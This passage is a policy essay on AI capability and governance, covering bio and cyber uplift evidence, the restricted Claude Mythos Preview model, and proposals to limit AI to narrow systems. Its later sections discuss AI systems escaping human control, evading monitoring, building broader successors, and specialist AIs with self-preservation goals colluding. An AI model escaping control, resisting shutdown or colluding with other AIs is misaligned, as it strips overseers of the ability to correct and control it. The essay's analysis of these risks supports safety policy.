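Later assessments support Sandbrink's prediction that language models and biological design tools would converge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose agents can now operate specialised biological tools for users who give instructions in ordinary language, and some biological models are flexible enough to count as general-purpose. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match leading experts on one test of biological design. Language models can thus do some of the work that Sandbrink assigned to design tools,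 so his distinction is now more useful for classifying dangers than for classifying software.

The evidence on access has become stronger but is still mixed. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts on a virology troubleshooting test. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards as a precaution. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Early ones found little or no effect, but in a later one, people using AI did substantially better on harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks than people using only the internet. These studies are small and go out of date quickly, and experts still disagree about whether AI mostly helps beginners or skilled people.

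Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological risk correspond roughly to Sandbrink's two effects. The first is whether a model could significantly help people with basic training produce known weapons. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had passed this threshold, and applied strong safeguards. The second is whether a model could help expert-backed teams create new weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not passed this one. The model showed more breadth than depth in testing, where experts found it very good at combining published work from several fields but weak at novel approaches and at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones.

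Safeguards on chatbots cover only part of the problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. In a survey of 375 such tools, only 3% had any safeguards. Another study rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the highest-performing tools therefore had high potential for misuse and was freely available.

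Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, a measure that would apply whether the customer had used a wide model, a specialised tool or no AI at all. Sandbrink wanted governments to make screening mandatory and to improve it as design tools improved. It is also the kind of control on a peripheral system that Sotos recommends.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of the model's skill in a different field, finding and exploiting software flaws. The company's safety policy did not require this restriction. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found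 them. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD.

Anthropic claimed that models like Mythos Preview could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at this work, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. That falls short of tall superintelligence in the sense used here. But elite researchers are rare, and the owner of a model can run thousands of copies, so a system can become dangerous in a strategic field before it exceeds the best specialists.

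Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates exploiting known flaws from finding new ones. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

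The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have searched much harder. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

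Independent tests also found limits. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. A skilled person might supply what the model lacked, so this limit is more reassuring about a model acting alone than about misuse.

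Anthropic describes the model's strength in security as a direct result of its broader capability, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its weaknesses. The company did not run a controlled test of this explanation, but it fits the training experiments in which coding shared some ability with other fields. The dangerous skill arrived in the company's most capable general model, whereas Sotos expected the most dangerous software to be narrow and to arrive well before anything general. The model's capabilities were still uneven. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought it had crossed a threshold in cybersecurity but that its other capabilities probably weren't similarly scary.

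In June 2026 Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, for general use. When its safeguards detect a request about cybersecurity, they pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Customers got the model's breadth without its most dangerous strength, cybersecurity. Anthropic considers the safeguards extremely difficult to break, though not impossible. In October it began offering qualified security professionals three levels of access to stronger capabilities.

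Restrictions like these keep *N* small only until other developers catch up. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead in April 2026, the earlier trend would have reached its skill at exploitation in about November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 given Epoch AI's uncertainty. The restriction gave defenders until roughly then to fix the flaws.

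## Would limiting AI to narrow systems be safer?

Anthropic released Fable 5 with the breadth of a general model but without its most dangerous strength. Other proposals would instead allow tall systems, such as a superhuman diagnostician, but prohibit or heavily restrict systems that are also broad.

### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent full AGI and superintelligence, at least until developers can guarantee their safety, and that companies should build powerful tools instead. He describes AGI as a combination of autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In his view, the most serious risks come from systems high in all three, because such systems could replace people altogether and nobody would know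 how to control them.

A system that lacks one of these properties is easier to manage. AlphaGo, for example, is highly capable but narrow, and a small language model is general but weak. Aguirre doesn't claim that such systems are safe. He compares tools to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in a different way from a pet tiger.

He would base regulation on how many of the properties a system has:

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
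|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Independent audits and an approved case that the risk of major harm is low |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | A guarantee of bounded risk, with a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
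| 4 | Any system above the computing caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A system is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, as AlphaFold does. A system is strong in generality if it has a wide scope, performs tasks its developers didn't specifically train it for, and can learn new ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 was strong in generality but not in the other two properties, so it belongs in tier 1 along with AlphaFold.

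Because regulation takes years, Aguirre would start with liability. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm those systems caused, even if nobody could prove carelessness. Executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Ordinary liability would apply if a developer showed that a system was small, weak, passive, provably controllable or narrow, which Aguirre defines as having "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks".

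The caps in tier 4 are 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running the system. The training cap is about 50 times Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4, and no developer had reached it when he wrote in March 2025. A regulator could enforce the caps without judging what a system can do. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, and the chips could be built to need regular permission to keep running and to verify their approximate location. If a chip answers a signed message within a thousandth of a second, it can't be more than 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

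The caps would weaken over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate held for the most capable models, after five years 10^27 operations would achieve what once took about 10^29 (2.5^5 is about 98). He would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate.

### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

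In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), the chief executive of Microsoft AI, proposed a similar restriction for his own company. He wants systems that address particular problems, "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy. He says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could control a system designed to keep getting smarter. He thinks a series of superintelligences for separate domains would pose "less severe" problems.

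Suleyman's main example is medicine. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes difficult cases for readers to diagnose. He reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system diagnosed 85% of them correctly, while doctors reached at most about 20% and ordered more expensive tests. These cases are unusually hard, so the gap could be much smaller for ordinary patients. The result is also evidence of the system's skill but doesn't show that it is safe. And although MAI-DxO does a narrow job, it works by coordinating general-purpose language models.

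Suleyman's other two examples are even broader. One is clean energy, which he expects to involve new materials, batteries, power grids and fusion. The other is a personal companion that helps people learn, work and cope with everyday life. A capable companion would be highly general by Aguirre's test.

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had previously limited what Suleyman could do (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). When he launched the superintelligence team in November 2025, the company said it would put human control ahead of maximum capability (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). A month later, he promised in an interview to stop developing any system that could "run away from us" (Bloomberg, 2025, *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*).

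By late 2026 the programme no longer focused mainly on narrow systems. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) announced seven models in June. Most do one kind of job, such as transcribing speech or editing images, but MAI-Thinking-1 is a reasoning model that Microsoft promoted partly for its general-purpose ability. According to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*, Suleyman described the models' capabilities as foundations for more advanced systems. The separate models may therefore be a step towards a broader system.

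GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (August 2026) reported that the superintelligence team, now led by Ali Farhadi, was building both generalist and specialised models. The specialised ones include a health model based on the Mayo Clinic's clinical data. Farhadi argued for them on commercial rather than safety grounds, saying they could match or beat larger models at a fraction of the cost.

In September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that will guide the development of its AI models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Under the code, Microsoft's AI must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways that people can understand (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Both requirements make as much sense for a general model as for a narrow one.

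### Why might a narrow system be safer?

The simplest reason to think a narrow system would be safer is that it can do fewer things. A chess program may make moves that no person could predict, but it will only play chess. General models are less predictable. Aguirre points out that GPT-4 learned to generate text and developed many abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended. There is good evidence for this difference, since both kinds of system have been in use for years.

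Limiting a system's range of tasks should also make it easier to test. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a regulator would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. For a system that does 100 unrelated kinds of task, the same assurance about each would take about 300,000 tests. But this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and even one task can involve a huge variety of situations. Driving is a single task, but doing it reliably enough requires extensive knowledge of the world.

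Third, a narrow system that worked against its overseers would probably lack the general knowledge it would need to escape human control, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The paper suggests using a general AI that takes no actions of its own to produce training data in one field, then training a narrow system on that data. If the field excluded skills such as persuasion and hacking, the narrow system could be superhuman at its work without being able to escape by itself. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) similarly observes that acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills.

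This reason has the least evidence, though it fits the range of abilities that the *International AI Safety Report* lists as relevant to loss of control. AlphaGo and AlphaFold pursue nothing outside their tasks, so their record doesn't show how well a narrow system would resist if it had a reason to. A better test would give narrow and general agents that are equally good at one job an incentive to evade monitoring, and compare how often they succeed.

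### Dangerous fields and combined systems

A narrow system can still be dangerous in its own field, as Sotos argues about savants. Aguirre accepts this for biology and says an expert virology AI should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. Computer security may need the same exception, and Microsoft already has a specialised cybersecurity model. Such exceptions work if regulators know in advance which fields are dangerous. A system in an unlisted field could remain in tier 1, where developers don't have to notify anyone before training.

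AI research would have to be on the list too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a narrow AI might find a way to create more capable versions of itself. A system that did only AI research could pass a test of narrowness and then build a broad successor. Aguirre suggests banning AI that can improve itself autonomously, which would cover the clearest cases but perhaps not a system whose proposals human researchers approved one by one.

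Developers could also combine narrow systems, as Belova and colleagues propose with their societies of specialists. Aguirre approves of composite systems if people can monitor the parts and stay in control. He would also count the computation of every network that contributes to an answer, including any that helped produce the training data.

But small specialists could stay far below his cap. Suppose each has 32 billion parameters, the top of the range that Belova and colleagues suggest, and trains on 10 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training one takes about 1.9 × 10^24 operations. An answer that drew on five of them would count as about 10^25 operations, a hundredth of the cap, even if the society included hundreds of other specialists. A regulator would therefore have to assess the breadth of the whole collection as well as the computation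 behind each answer.

Specialist AIs with a goal of self-preservation might even collude, each supplying skills the others lacked. Aguirre's requirement that AI components communicate in ways people can follow, even when other ways are more efficient, would make collusion easier to detect. It would also reduce some of the speed that makes combined systems attractive.

### What would people give up?

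General models now produce the best results in some fields, including mathematics, so a limit on breadth could also limit depth. Aguirre replies that people can supply the breadth. Biologists and chemists with powerful tools could still speed up medicine, though he admits cures would take longer than with AGI. He thinks the delay is worth it because people can build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, but may not be able to undo a disaster.

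That argument depends on other developers also waiting. Suleyman describes this as a collective action problem, because less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. Aguirre proposes addressing it with an agreement that includes at least the United States and China, enforced through the chip controls.

On some commercial tasks, specialised models perform about as well as broader ones. Microsoft AI says its coding model, with 5 billion parameters, scored 51% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, while MAI-Thinking-1, which uses 35 billion parameters at a time, scored 53%. Microsoft also tuned its models for the consultancy McKinsey's tasks, and reports that they beat GPT-5.5 on quality at a tenth of the cost. These are the company's own figures, and the McKinsey result came from adapting existing models, so it doesn't show that a developer could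 get the same quality without broad training first.

Some systems may acquire depth partly through breadth. *On the creation of narrow AI* studies two obstacles to building strong narrow models. First, skills can form a hierarchy, so a network sometimes has to train on a wide range of tasks to learn a particular narrow skill. Second, pruning a general model down to one skill by deleting parts of the network can damage that skill or leave traces of the unwanted ones, because skills aren't neatly separated into different parts. The paper compares methods of narrowing on images of handwritten digits and on language models.

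Aguirre mentions a compromise in which a developer spends half of a fixed computing budget on general training and the other half on a few chosen fields. The resulting system might be superhuman in those fields and nearly human-level elsewhere. It could be very useful, but it would be hard to describe as narrow.

### What could a rule measure?

European Union law already distinguishes general models from narrow ones. The AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act allows such models but gives their providers extra duties, including transparency requirements. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how to apply the definition.

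The guidelines presume a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, among other kinds of output. An earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22, according to the law firm Freshfields. The threshold is only indicative, so a model below it may qualify if it is broad enough, and a model above it may not.

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the guidelines' example of a speech transcription model. The model generates text and exceeds the computing threshold, but it isn't general-purpose because it "can only competently perform a narrow set of tasks". Models for image upscaling and weather modelling are also likely to fall outside the definition. A tall system could therefore use a great deal of computing power and still avoid the duties for general-purpose models.

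Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) objects that "significant generality" remains undefined. The test is easy to apply to a transcription model but would be much harder to apply to one that only does mathematics. Such a model writes text, and whether it performs one task or many depends on whether number theory and geometry count as separate tasks.

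Aguirre's definitions have a similar problem. He classes AlphaGo as narrow but MuZero, a later DeepMind program that works out the rules of games for itself, as general. MuZero's learning method applies to many games, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each, and each copy would count as narrow if the definitions were applied to finished programs rather than to methods.

A regulator could measure several other things, though each has a weakness:

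| Measure | What a regulator could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the data cover fields such as hacking or persuasion | Many specialists start from a model with broad pretraining |
| Range of tasks | Scores in fields outside the intended one | A low score may not mean that the ability is missing |
| Autonomy | Whether the system completes long tasks without help | Other software can turn a passive model into an agent |
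| Compute | Operations used in training and in use | It doesn't measure breadth directly |

Training data would be most informative for a system trained from scratch. For a specialist system adapted from a general model, the regulator would need records of the general model's pretraining as well as the specialised data.

Testing the range of tasks a model can do comes closest to measuring what the proposals would limit. A rule could allow any score in the intended field but set a maximum elsewhere, especially in dangerous fields. Proving that a model lacks an ability is difficult, because its score can collapse when only the wording around the questions changes, as Li and colleagues found. A regulator would have to try different wordings, and probably some extra training, before concluding that a model couldn't do something.

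Aguirre's test of autonomy covers systems that are already autonomous and those that someone could easily make autonomous. He admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable model that nobody could easily turn into an agent. If so, few such models would qualify for his exemption for passive systems, and developers who wanted the exemption would have to limit generality or intelligence instead.

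Compute is the easiest of the four to measure, and it separates some narrow systems from general ones fairly well. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold took roughly 2 × 10^20 operations, about 100,000 times fewer than GPT-4. A limit of 10^22 operations would have allowed AlphaFold and stopped GPT-4. It would probably also rule out a tall system in mathematics if that system had to learn most of the subject by reading.
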